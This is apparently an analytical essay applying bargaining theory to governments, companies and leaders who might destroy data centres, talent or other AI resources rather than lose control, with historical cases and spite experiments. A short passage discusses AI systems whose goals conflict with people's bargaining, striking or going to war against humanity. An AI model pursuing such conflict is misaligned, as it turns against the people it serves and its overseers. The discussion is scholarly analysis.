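# Bargaining with actors who prefer mutual destruction to losing control over AI

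## The bargaining problem and the parties to it

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and political science, studies how parties with partly opposed interests divide something they all want, and why they sometimes fight over it instead. Governments and companies now want control over artificial intelligence (AI), and they cannot all have it. Some of them could respond to losing control by wrecking what the winner gets. For example, a government can bomb the data centres that run a rival's AI, and a company's engineers can resign together, leaving the winner of a boardroom dispute with much less than it fought for.

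Mutual destruction is a puzzle for bargaining theory because it wastes value. Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* that fighting over a pie usually leaves a smaller pie, so some division of the whole pie would normally have given each side more than it has after the fight. Rational parties ought to find that division, and mostly they do. But some parties choose destruction anyway, and a few seem to prefer it to any outcome that leaves the rival in charge.

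### Terms

In this section, A is the side that is ahead or about to take control, and B is the side that may destroy the prize rather than concede it.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no deal. The idea goes back to the mathematician John Nash, who in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave no cooperation a value of zero for both bargainers and measured every possible deal as a gain from there. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to disagreement. The surplus is what there is to divide, minus what each side could secure without a deal.

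Nash kept to the simple case in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, as when two people swap a book for a pen. That case does not fit B, who can make A much worse off without A's consent. Esteban and Sakovics offer a better fit by describing the disagreement point as the outcome of some presumably wasteful interaction that follows when talks fail. The disagreement point then depends on what each side is able and willing to do to the other.

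A threat is an announcement that one will do harm unless the other side gives way. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds. A state that threatens to fight if attacked is only reporting its own incentives. Other threats concern an act that the threatener would have no reason to perform, before or after the event, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A party that truly prefers destruction to defeat is making the first kind of threat. It would want to carry out the threat once defeat was the only alternative, and its difficulty is getting A to believe that.

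### Fearon's model

The standard account of why a deal should exist comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the winner takes the whole prize, and the war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so both sides prefer any peaceful split that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

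Suppose the prize is worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 to A and 30 − 10 = 20 to B. A will reject any share below 60, and B will accept any split that leaves A no more than 80, so both prefer a split that gives A between 60 and 80 to war. The surplus from a deal is 20, the total the two sides would lose by fighting.

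Where in the range they end up depends on the bargaining model. Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, splits the surplus equally and gives A 70 and B 30. In Fearon's model, A demands 80, the top of the range, if it can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows B's costs.

In Fearon's version the costs sit apart from the prize, like soldiers lost in a war over a province. For AI the more interesting case is damage to the prize itself. Powell uses a variant in which fighting destroys a fraction *d* of whatever is in dispute. Keeping the prize at 100 and A's chance of winning at 0.7, the range changes like this:

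| Fraction destroyed | Fighting is worth to A | Fighting is worth to B | Splits both prefer (A's share) | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56 | 24 | 56 to 76 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 15 | 35 to 85 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 |

The last row makes the puzzle worse. When a fight would ruin everything, both sides do better with almost any split, however lopsided. By this calculation, the most destructive threats should be the easiest to settle.

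So either something prevents the parties from reaching an available deal, or they value the outcomes in a way the table leaves out. Fearon concentrates on obstacles to a deal, but he acknowledges that his argument fails for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Spite, the willingness to accept losses to make a rival lose, undermines the argument in a similar way. He also sets aside leaders who collect the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he believes such cases matter a great deal in practice. And he assumes that leaders do not like gambles that risk total defeat, with Hitler as a possible exception.

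### Why bargaining fails

Fearon identifies three reasons why rational parties might miss a deal that both would prefer. One is private information combined with a motive to lie about it. Suppose A does not know whether a war would do B 10 points of damage or only 2. B will let A have up to 80 in the first case and up to 72 in the second. A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the damage would be 10. Demanding 72 gets A 72 for certain. Demanding 80 gets A 80 three times in four and a war worth 60 to A the rest of the time, for an average of 75. If A is rational, it therefore demands 80 and accepts a one-in-four chance of war.

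Asking B does not help, since both kinds of B would claim to be the tough one. Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning was true, but it changed little in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Disagreement about strength can also prevent a deal. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6, A wants at least 60 and B at least 50 of a prize worth 100, so no split satisfies both.

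The second reason is commitment problems, where a deal would suit both sides but one of them cannot be relied on to keep it. A party that expects to be far stronger next year cannot easily promise today not to use that strength. Fearon also considers two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. If A wins with probability 0.85 when it strikes first and 0.55 when B does, attacking first is worth 75 to A and 35 to B. These values again add up to 110, so no split removes both sides' temptation to attack. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. He argues that even in 1914 leaders did not reason that way, and that first-strike advantages more plausibly narrow the range of acceptable deals than eliminate it.

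His third reason, which he finds the least convincing, is that some goods cannot be divided. For example, only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne. But disputes usually involve several issues, and parties can add side payments or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause. Suppose A and B hold a draw in which A gets the whole prize with probability 0.7. The draw is worth 70 to A and 30 to B, compared with 60 and 20 from the war, and the prize is never divided. But the loser of the draw still has its weapons and a reason to use them, so it cannot credibly promise in advance to accept the result. On Powell's account, there are two causes of failure rather than three, and when someone declares a prize impossible to share, the main obstacle is this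 commitment problem.

That correction matters for AI because profits, access and board seats can be divided well enough, even though "only one side can control it" sounds like a claim about the technology itself. B has to worry about whether A will still honour B's share once A no longer needs to.

Powell also cautions against explaining all war as misunderstanding. Models built on private information imply that, if both sides knew all the facts, a satisfied state would always rather appease a dissatisfied one than fight, however much it had to give up. Britain in 1939 does not fit these models, because its leaders became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they learned more about his aims. Better information can therefore lead a state to choose war as well as help it find a deal. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions for war are necessary but not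 sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute meeting them ends in war is largely a matter of chance.

### What "control over AI" can mean

People use "control over AI" to mean at least three different things. It can mean control of a particular model or company, which includes the power to decide what the model learns to do and who may use it, and to hire and fire the chief executive. It can mean control of the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI. Or it can mean a country's independence from a rival that has stronger AI.

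National independence is the hardest of these to split and has the highest stakes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models it as a game between two states. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. State B's worst outcome is that A uses the lead to override B's sovereignty. A knows whether it would do this, but B must choose whether to start a preventive conflict before finding out. Both of Fearon's serious obstacles are present here.

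*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons both for and against expecting a state to risk ruin to stop a rival's AI programme. A government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival about to gain a decisive advantage, and Washington ran that risk over Cuba in 1962. But the fear has to be vivid before a government will fight, and policymakers may dismiss the whole prospect as science fiction. A strike also might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to picture a war to stop a nuclear-armed state from doing something that looks harmless.

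Much writing on AI races also assumes that everyone ranks the outcomes in the same order. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats winning as being as good as losing is bad, and ruin, in which an AI escapes everyone's control, as the worst outcome. In one example, ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, so neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause once the chance of ruin passes 10 percent. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because nobody loses while both sides pause. The reassuring result does depend on both parties dreading ruin, and a party that prefers shared ruin to defeat ranks the two worst outcomes in the opposite order.

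### What the parties can wreck

Data centres are the only AI resource that armed forces have recently attacked in large numbers. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, the Russian internet company, within four days, then one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one serving the social network VKontakte. Yandex had run drills for losing one of its six sites. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) reports that most experts expected repairs to take months if not years. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin notes that the supercomputers at the Yandex sites ran on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. He still expects little effect on the global AI race because Russia was already years behind.

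The motive is less clear than the damage. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the strikes as apparently aimed at Moscow's AI plans, while Martin calls the Yandex attacks retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Either way, Ukraine was damaging an enemy's property during a war and gave up nothing it might have owned itself. The episode is therefore good evidence that B could carry out such a threat, but no evidence that anyone prefers destruction to losing.

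A strike destroys less when copies of what it hits exist elsewhere. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. For two of the sites, Amazon later concluded that it could not restore data stored nowhere else, but most customers had recovered from backups or copies in other regions. In Powell's terms, *d* was close to 1 for some of the data and close to 0 for the rest.

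The same question applies to the other resources. Chip plants, like data centres, are large, fixed and slow to rebuild. Model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, are files, so deleting one copy achieves nothing if A holds another. Publishing them ends A's exclusive possession but leaves the model intact. Skilled staff can leave and take their knowledge with them, possibly to a competitor. Trust among users, regulators or rival governments is the easiest of these resources to damage, and it cannot be restored from a backup.

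### The parties

Fearon had states in mind. They have armies, and no court above them can enforce a bargain. Companies can use courts and contracts, which ought to ease the commitment problem. But a company's board, investors and chief executive may want different things, as may the factions inside a government, so B may not have a single set of preferences. Powell shows that factions unable to bind each other to a division at home can end up in a war abroad that a unified state would have avoided.

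Staff rarely own the AI in dispute, but they can withhold their work. Schelling gave strikes as one example of a threat that hurts both sides.

AI systems could become parties to the bargaining. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. He argues that they would need only enough collective decision-making to compete with a government, not a government of their own. This could begin with something as small as a strike at a company that employs them.

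The condition about power sets both a lower and an upper limit. A system much weaker than people poses little threat, while a vastly stronger one has no need to bargain because it would lose almost nothing by fighting. The upper limit applies to human rivals too. As A's lead grows, *c*<sub>A</sub> falls towards zero, and B's only leverage becomes its remaining ability to damage things A wants intact.

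## What it means to prefer destruction to losing control

A destruction-preferring party would rather see the contested good destroyed, even if that badly harms the party itself, than lose all control over it. The party may still prefer many other outcomes to destruction, such as a minority stake, a veto over some uses of the AI, or a reliable promise of safety from whoever ends up with it.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to whoever controls it, and A is about to take it. B can destroy it but would suffer 20 points of damage elsewhere, so destruction is worth −20 to B. If losing everything to A is worth 0 to B, B gives way. But suppose B puts total loss at −50, for some reason beyond the prize itself, and each point of the prize that B keeps adds one point. B then prefers destruction to any share below 30. A gets nothing from a ruined prize, so the two can bargain over any split that gives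 B between 30 and 100. B's preference rules out the splits A would like best, but most splits remain possible.

A deal can still fail if A cannot credibly offer that much. If A could later take back all but 25 of what it promised, B would expect to end up with 25 and would destroy the prize, even though both sides would be happy with a binding 60–40 split. So when B says "never", A needs to know how much would be enough, and that depends on why B ranks total loss so low.

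### Five sources of the threat

Five quite different parties could threaten to destroy the prize before letting A have it.

One such actor is spiteful. Suppose each point A gets costs B half a point. If A gets all 100 points, the outcome is worth −50 to B. If B gets 20 and A gets 80, it is worth 20 − 40 = −20, the same as destruction, so B's minimum acceptable share is 20. The best evidence of spite is that B pays to reduce A's winnings when it has nothing to protect and nobody to impress. Experimenters look for this by letting people pay to destroy a stranger's money. A can satisfy a spiteful B by giving points up as well as by sharing them. If A gave 60 points to third parties that B does not resent, B would accept a share of zero.

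Another B is afraid of being eliminated. It values its own elimination at −100 and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that A will eliminate it once A is in control, so total loss is worth −60. A bigger share helps little, because B would lose the share if A eliminated it. Half the prize is worth 0.4 × 50 − 60 = −40, and B would still rather destroy it. But if a guarantee brings the danger below 0.2, B will accept even a share of zero. This is why the definition of the minimum acceptable share includes "weakest protection". A frightened B asks for inspections and for weapons it can keep, and it relaxes when A becomes less able to hurt it.

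Sometimes a leader prefers destruction to losing control even though his country does not. He may expect prison, worth −100 to him, unless B gets at least half the prize. If destroying the prize gives him an even chance of avoiding prison, he values destruction at −50, ignoring the 20 points of damage because the country bears it. Safe exile, worth perhaps −30 to him, would remove his reason to choose destruction. Evidence of such a case includes a difference between the leader's preferences and those of his likely successors, and the fate of earlier leaders who lost.

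B is committed if it would originally have given way but has since taken a step, such as making a public vow or setting up an automatic system, that makes giving way damaging or impossible. The evidence for this is the step itself and any sign that B is privately looking for a way out of it. A can help B undo the step, or write a deal that B can accept without literally breaking its vow.

Finally, B may be bluffing. It assigns total loss a value of 0 and would back down without any concession. A bluffer tends to skip preparations that take a lot of resources, though it will copy easier ones. A small concession lets it retreat without embarrassment, but also teaches it that bluffing works.

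The table shows how each B would respond to three final offers, assuming that the committed B has vowed to destroy the prize unless it gets 30.

| Source of the threat | 30 points | No share, but a guarantee that cuts the danger of elimination to 0.1 | No share, but safe exile for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | Accepts | Destroys | Destroys |
| Fear of elimination | Destroys | Accepts | Destroys |
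| Leader's private stakes | Destroys | Destroys | Accepts |
| Prior commitment | Accepts | Destroys | Destroys |
| Bluff | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

A can therefore learn from a refusal. A government that turns down money and asks for inspectors is probably afraid. However, these three offers don't distinguish spite from commitment, and a bluffer may refuse all of them for a while in the hope of a fourth offer. Real parties also have mixed motives, as in both historical cases below.

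### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists have studied the leader's private stakes mostly in wars. A leader gambles for resurrection when he continues a losing war because he would lose his position if he stopped. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) traces this behavior to the way the public controls its leaders. Voters usually know much less about a foreign conflict than the head of state does, so they cannot tell whether going to war was sensible. Instead, they judge by the result and remove leaders who lose. This discourages reckless wars, but it also leads those who are already losing to continue wars that a well-informed public would end.

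What leaders expect to happen to them after losing power also affects whether they keep fighting. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared how often leaders of democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes kept power, lost it, or lost it and also suffered exile, prison or death. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to suffer the extra punishment after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one. They therefore gain little by accepting moderate terms and prefer to fight on for a chance of something better. Wars that mixed regimes lost lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides. The risk of punishment also depends on how a leader loses office. In Goemans's *Which Way Out?* (2008), about 8 percent of leaders who lost office by their country's normal rules were exiled, jailed or killed, compared with 80 percent of those removed by coups and other irregular means.

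The gamble can occur even when everyone, including the public, knows the facts. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) models this case with a leader who cares only about staying in office, for which he needs the support of more than half of his backers. In the simplest version, each backer supports him with a probability equal to the share *x* of the disputed good that he wins. With *n* backers, he stays in office with a probability of about Φ(√*n*(*x* − ½)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

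If the leader has 200 backers and accepts a settlement that gives the country 45 points out of 100, he has a 24 percent chance of survival. A gamble with equal chances of 55 and 35 points has the same average for the country but raises his chance to 39 percent. Equal chances of 50 and 30 would give the country 5 points less on average, yet his chance would still be 25 percent. He can prefer these gambles without liking risk, because when he is below half, the points he might gain raise his chance of survival more than the points he might lose lower it. His backers would be better off promising to spare him if he accepted poor terms, but he has no reason to believe them.

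Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany in the winter of 1916–17. Its leaders wanted a peace that would let them survive politically at home, but Britain would not offer one. The German leaders began unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war.

This behaviour falls short of preferring destruction. The German leaders accepted a high risk of disaster for some chance of a tolerable peace, and they would have had no reason to take that risk if disaster had been certain. The research is therefore good evidence that leaders will risk ruin to save themselves, but much weaker evidence that they will choose it. It also suggests negotiating with different leaders. In a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, Prorok found that leaders responsible for the war conceded less and were more likely to fight on to an extreme outcome. A successor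 with no blame for the war may accept terms that the original leader could not.

### Hitler's destruction order

Hitler came much closer to choosing ruin outright in March 1945. American troops had captured a bridge over the Rhine, and the German army's last offensive had failed. On 18 March Albert Speer, the armaments minister, warned Hitler in a memorandum that the economy would collapse within four to eight weeks, and urged him to preserve what the population would need afterwards. The next day Hitler ordered the destruction of all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in the Reich that the enemy might use.

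The order and Speer's protest of 29 March, both in Hitler and Speer (1945), *Hitler’s “Scorched Earth” Decree (Nero Decree)*, contain different reasons for the destruction. In the order, Hitler presents it as a way to weaken the enemy, and calls it a mistake to think that Germany could use the installations again after recapturing lost territory. In his letter, Speer writes that Hitler told him on the evening of 18 March that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too, and that there was no need to preserve even the basis of a primitive existence for the survivors, because the nation had proved to be the weaker one.

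Speer was not a neutral witness. Roy (2016) argues that he later manipulated the story of his resistance to this order to present himself as the "gentleman Nazi". But he addressed the letter to Hitler himself, eleven days after the conversation, and included the words "unless I have misunderstood you". He is unlikely to have invented Hitler's side of the conversation in a letter meant for Hitler.

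If the letter is accurate, Hitler preferred destroying Germany to losing it. Fear of elimination explains this poorly. By Speer's account at his trial, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), the orders that followed covered waterworks and stores of food and clothing, which a government worried about its people's survival would have kept. Bluffing explains it no better, since Hitler sent the order to his own commanders and asked the Allies for nothing in return. Speer thought that Hitler had confused his own fate with that of the German people, which would make this mainly a case of private stakes. Hitler also acted out of spite, though he directed much of it at the Germans who had failed him. Nobody can say what his minimum acceptable share was, because Germany faced unconditional surrender and no intermediate offer tested it.

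Hitler preferred destruction to losing control, but he depended on other people to carry it out. He had assigned the demolition of military targets and bridges to the army, and of industry to the Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional chiefs. They in turn needed engineers, explosives and the cooperation of people who expected to go on living in Germany. Speer testified that he had explosives in the Ruhr dropped down mine shafts, hid other stocks and armed important plants against demolition squads. He also tried to convince local army commanders that the task made no sense. Hitler's government had also ordered a mass evacuation, and Speer said that he stopped most of it by talking to local authorities, while a senior official at party headquarters held up the orders.

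Hitler's threats enforced the destruction order only in some places. He had eight officers shot over a failure to destroy a bridge and announced the executions as a warning, which Speer said made the orders about bridges extremely difficult to disobey. By the end of March, according to the National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* (2020), Hitler had given Speer sole authority to carry out the order, even though he realised Speer would almost certainly obstruct it. The museum quotes the historian Ian Kershaw, who regarded the failure to implement the order as the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was fading.

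Speer had his opportunity because destroying a country's infrastructure takes many people and many days. He would not have had it if Hitler could have destroyed Germany's infrastructure alone with one command. The threat that A faces from B therefore depends on how many people must cooperate to carry it out and what they expect to lose.

### Castro's letter

In October 1962 Fidel Castro seemed ready to accept ruin, but he had to ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to bring it about. The United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Castro expected an American attack within one to three days. He wrote to Khrushchev on 26 October, in a letter that appears in Khrushchev and Castro's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). He thought an air attack on particular targets was more likely than an invasion. But if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must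 never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever". He added: "However harsh and terrible the solution, there would be no other."

Khrushchev took this as a proposal to start a nuclear war and rejected it on 30 October. He told Castro that it was wrong, that it would have begun a thermonuclear world war, and that Cuba would have burned first. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," he wrote, but to lose as little as possible and win more later. Khrushchev's *Notes of N.S. Khrushchev [on a Letter to Fidel Castro]* (1962), which he made before dictating the reply, attribute the suggestion to desperation. They compare Castro to a peasant who is saved from a bear and then complains that his rescuer's axe has ruined the skin.

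Castro objected that he had been misunderstood. According to Alekseev's *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), Castro said he meant a nuclear strike only in response to aggression, with Soviet people dying alongside Cubans. Alekseev replied that the translation was correct and Moscow had understood the condition, but that even then Moscow should look for other means before using nuclear arms. Thirty years later, Alekseev told a conference in Havana that neither he nor the colleague who had helped him translate the letter had perfect Spanish.

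The condition matters to the definition because, even if Castro preferred destruction to occupation, he plainly did not prefer it to every compromise. He drew his line at occupation, not at the air attack he thought more likely. He was furious when Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade, but on 28 October he told his anti-aircraft batteries to hold their fire while negotiations lasted. He soon welcomed Brazilian mediation, provided the United States accepted five demands, including the closure of its base at Guantánamo.

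It's less certain that Castro preferred destruction to occupation. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) describes him as ready to sacrifice his country to promote the socialist cause. But he also believed that an invasion would become a nuclear war whatever he did, and he had reason to. According to Unredacted, there were 43,000 Soviet combat troops on the island, some of them with nuclear cruise missiles within fifteen miles of Guantánamo. If he thought an invasion would bring destruction anyway, his letter was advice about who should fire first, and occupation without nuclear war was not one of the options he was weighing.

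Castro's letter of 31 October, quoted in dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, is better evidence. In it, he says he had known that a nuclear war would annihilate Cuba, and that this "didn't prompt us to ask you to yield". Withdrawing the missiles was a real alternative, and he had not asked for it. But he wrote the letter after the danger had passed, when he was angry and had a reputation to defend.

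A party that cannot order mutual destruction may still be able to provoke it. The missiles were Soviet, so the decision about nuclear war lay with Khrushchev, who did not share Castro's ranking. But Castro controlled anti-aircraft guns and had mobilised fifty batteries with orders to shoot. Khrushchev worried that if they downed an American plane, the Pentagon would have a pretext to attack.

The pledge Khrushchev obtained was also the kind of offer that suits a frightened party, since it addressed Cuba's survival. Castro did not trust it. Khrushchev agreed that an American promise was not enough and pointed to the conventional weapons Cuba would keep.

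### Would a state choose ruin over a rival's superintelligence?

For AI, the largest version of the threat is a state that would accept general ruin to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The argument that a rational state would do this needs four premises:

1. Losing the race means elimination.
2. Ruin is no worse than elimination.
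3. No deal exists between victory and defeat.
4. The person who decides has the same stakes as the country.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a good case for the first. Nuclear states are safe from each other because each can retaliate after an attack. A superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive military advantage would have to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate, and a state about to lose that ability would reasonably see a threat to its existence. The assumption that superintelligence will have this power comes from people who want the United States to race for it. Katzke and Futerman don't assert it themselves, but argue that if it is true, racing is dangerous.

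The best reply is that a rival's government would have to be confident of several uncertain things. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists three: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose a government puts these at 50, 60 and 30 percent, each assuming the previous ones are true. The chance of elimination is then 9 percent, well below the 20 percent at which the frightened B described earlier begins to prefer destruction. But the first two figures would rise as the American lead became obvious, so this reply is strongest early in a race.

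The second premise is the weakest. A conquered country still has people in it, and they may recover some freedom later. Khrushchev made this point to Castro, and Speer relied on a similar idea in his memorandum when he asked for a basis on which Germans could eventually rebuild. Katzke and Futerman do not defend the premise either. They accept that full nuclear retaliation would threaten a state about as badly as a rival's superintelligence would, so they expect a government to try to contain the war by limiting its attack to cyber operations, conventional weapons or perhaps tactical nuclear ones.

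A government can start a catastrophic war even if it does not prefer destruction to losing control. A state that values ruin at −100 and subjugation at −60 prefers subjugation to ruin. But it would still launch an attack with a 30 percent chance of ruin, worth −30, if the attack were otherwise sure to prevent subjugation and had no other downsides.

Civil wars offer some support for the third premise. *Civil War Termination* (2013) explains that rebels often have to fight for "all or nothing", because once they disband, the government can go back on its concessions. States that make peace with each other usually keep their armies, which help them hold the other side to the deal. A state whose nuclear weapons had become useless would be in the rebels' position, but until then its weapons let it help enforce some deals. Katzke and Futerman propose mutual restraint with verification, which they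 think both sides would prefer to racing. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that a rival does not need complete reassurance, only enough not to attack. It concedes that its proposed measures would probably not be enough for a rival certain of all three dangers. As Powell's argument about indivisible goods would suggest, the difficulty is making a deal last rather than a shortage of possible deals.

The research on losing leaders undermines the fourth premise. A ruler who expects prison or death after a defeat may risk a war that his country would be better off avoiding, while one promised a comfortable exile may surrender when the country would be better off resisting. Khrushchev mentioned another private consideration when he told Castro that the survivors of a nuclear war would have blamed the leaders who failed to prevent it.

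## Spite: paying to leave a rival worse off

A spiteful party may choose destruction even when it has nothing to protect, unlike a frightened government or a leader who expects prison. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines an agent as spiteful if it values frustrating what others want for its own sake, at least under some conditions. They wrote the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could lead to extremely bad outcomes.

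Envy, revenge and deterrence can all lead to the same act as spite. Envy is discomfort at being behind. Psychologists distinguish benign envy, which makes people try to catch up, from malicious envy, which makes them want to pull the other person down. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to study language models. Even malicious envy should fade once the two are level, whereas a spiteful party would go on taking from a rival who already had less. Someone who wants revenge wishes harm only on those who have wronged him. Macé and colleagues count this as a form of spite, along with hatred of a particular group, because the harm is still the goal. Deterrent punishment is meant to improve later behaviour, so it has no purpose in a single anonymous encounter that nobody else will hear about, the kind experimenters use to look for spite.

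### A formula for spite

In the simplest formula, B's satisfaction is *u* = *x* − *sy*, where *x* is B's share, *y* is A's share and *s* measures B's spite. If *s* is 0, B cares only about its own share. If *s* is 0.25, B would give up one point to make A lose more than four.

Suppose there are 100 points to divide and destruction leaves both sides with zero. A share of *x* is then worth *x* − *s*(100 − *x*) to B, so B's minimum acceptable share is 100*s*/(1 + *s*). This is 20 when *s* is 0.25 and 50 when *s* is 1. The spiteful B in the previous section had an *s* of 0.5, so its minimum would normally be about 33. It accepted 20 because it would also have lost 20 points elsewhere by destroying the prize.

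An envious B loses satisfaction only while it is behind. If each point of the gap costs it α points, its minimum acceptable share is 100α/(1 + 2α), which rises more slowly:

| Strength of the motive (*s* or α) | Minimum acceptable share if B is spiteful | Minimum acceptable share if B is envious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 25 |
| 1 | 50 | 33 |
| 3 | 75 | 43 |

B never holds out for more than half, however strong its envy, because an even split leaves it nothing to envy. If B rejects an even split, A should look for another motive.

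A may be spiteful too. A deal then exists only if the two minimum shares add up to no more than 100, or

*s*<sub>A</sub>/(1 + *s*<sub>A</sub>) + *s*<sub>B</sub>/(1 + *s*<sub>B</sub>) ≤ 1.

Multiplying through by (1 + *s*<sub>A</sub>)(1 + *s*<sub>B</sub>) and cancelling gives *s*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1. If A's *s* is 0.5 and B's is 1, A needs 33 points and B needs 50, so any split that gives A 33 to 50 points works. If A's *s* is 2 and B's is still 1, A needs 67 and no split satisfies both. A party with no spite can always make a deal with a spiteful one, though a rival with an *s* of 9 would leave it at most 10 points.

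This condition assumes that destruction would make the two sides lose only the prize. If A would also lose 100 points elsewhere, a B with an *s* of 0.25 values that loss at 25 points, and its minimum acceptable share doubles from 20 to 40. If A would lose 400 points elsewhere, B will accept nothing less than the whole prize. Extra losses to B lower its minimum, and 25 points of them would cancel out the effect of A's 100. So when a threat would destroy much more than the prize, even mild spite can rule out a deal if most of the damage falls on A.

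### People in the laboratory

The ultimatum game is the simplest test. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the meta-analyses that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses for its human benchmarks, people offer 40 percent on average and reject 16 percent of offers. Someone who rejects 20 points out of 100 gives up 20 to deprive the other player of 80, which requires an *s* of at least 0.25 in the formula.

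People might also reject low offers on principle. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) built a model to separate the two explanations. Each player cares about his own money, dislikes being behind with strength α, and gives weight κ to what would happen if everyone behaved as he does. They prove that, as long as κ is below 1, a player rejects some positive offers if and only if α is above zero, so moral concern alone never leads to a rejection. But it amplifies the effect of α by reducing the weight a player puts on his own money. If players value money in proportion to its amount, someone with an α of 0.25 and no moral concern accepts no less than 17 points out of 100. With a κ of 0.5, his minimum rises to 25, provided he would offer at least that much himself.

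Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call α spite, although it is closer to envy as defined above. Spite and envy are hard to tell apart in the ultimatum game because offers above half are rare. Their paper uses data from an earlier experiment to predict that two types of people will reject low offers. One type would give nothing away if allowed to divide the money alone, while the other would give away a substantial share. A therefore cannot conclude from a refusal that B is simply mean. The proof also depends on the model leaving out reciprocity, the wish to answer unkindness with unkindness, which probably explains many real rejections.

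According to the formula, the size of the prize should not affect whether B rejects a given percentage, because B's sacrifice and A's loss grow in proportion. Early evidence from Indonesia supported this. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron (1995) raised the prize to three times the average participant's monthly spending, and responders remained just as willing to reject a given percentage. But proposers became slightly more generous as the stakes rose, which probably left fewer low offers to reject.

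Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, used much larger prizes and designed their experiment to produce many low offers. As the prize grew, responders rejected the same percentage less often, and rejections approached zero. At the top stake, worth about a year's income, they turned down only one offer in 24, according to a blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015). A responder who rejects 20 percent of a year's income gives up more than two months' pay, compared with two dollars when the prize is ten dollars, and few people resent a stingy offer enough to give up that much.

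An ultimatum-game responder might find the offer insulting, but money-burning experiments involve no offer. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports an experiment with 116 people in groups of four at Warwick University. The players placed bets for ten rounds, and two players in each group, chosen by alphabetical order, received extra money that everyone could see. Those two ended up with about £11 on average and the others with about £6. Each player could then anonymously destroy the others' money, paying between 2 and 25 pence for each pound destroyed, and nobody could gain by it. In total, 62.5 percent of players destroyed something, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of his earnings.

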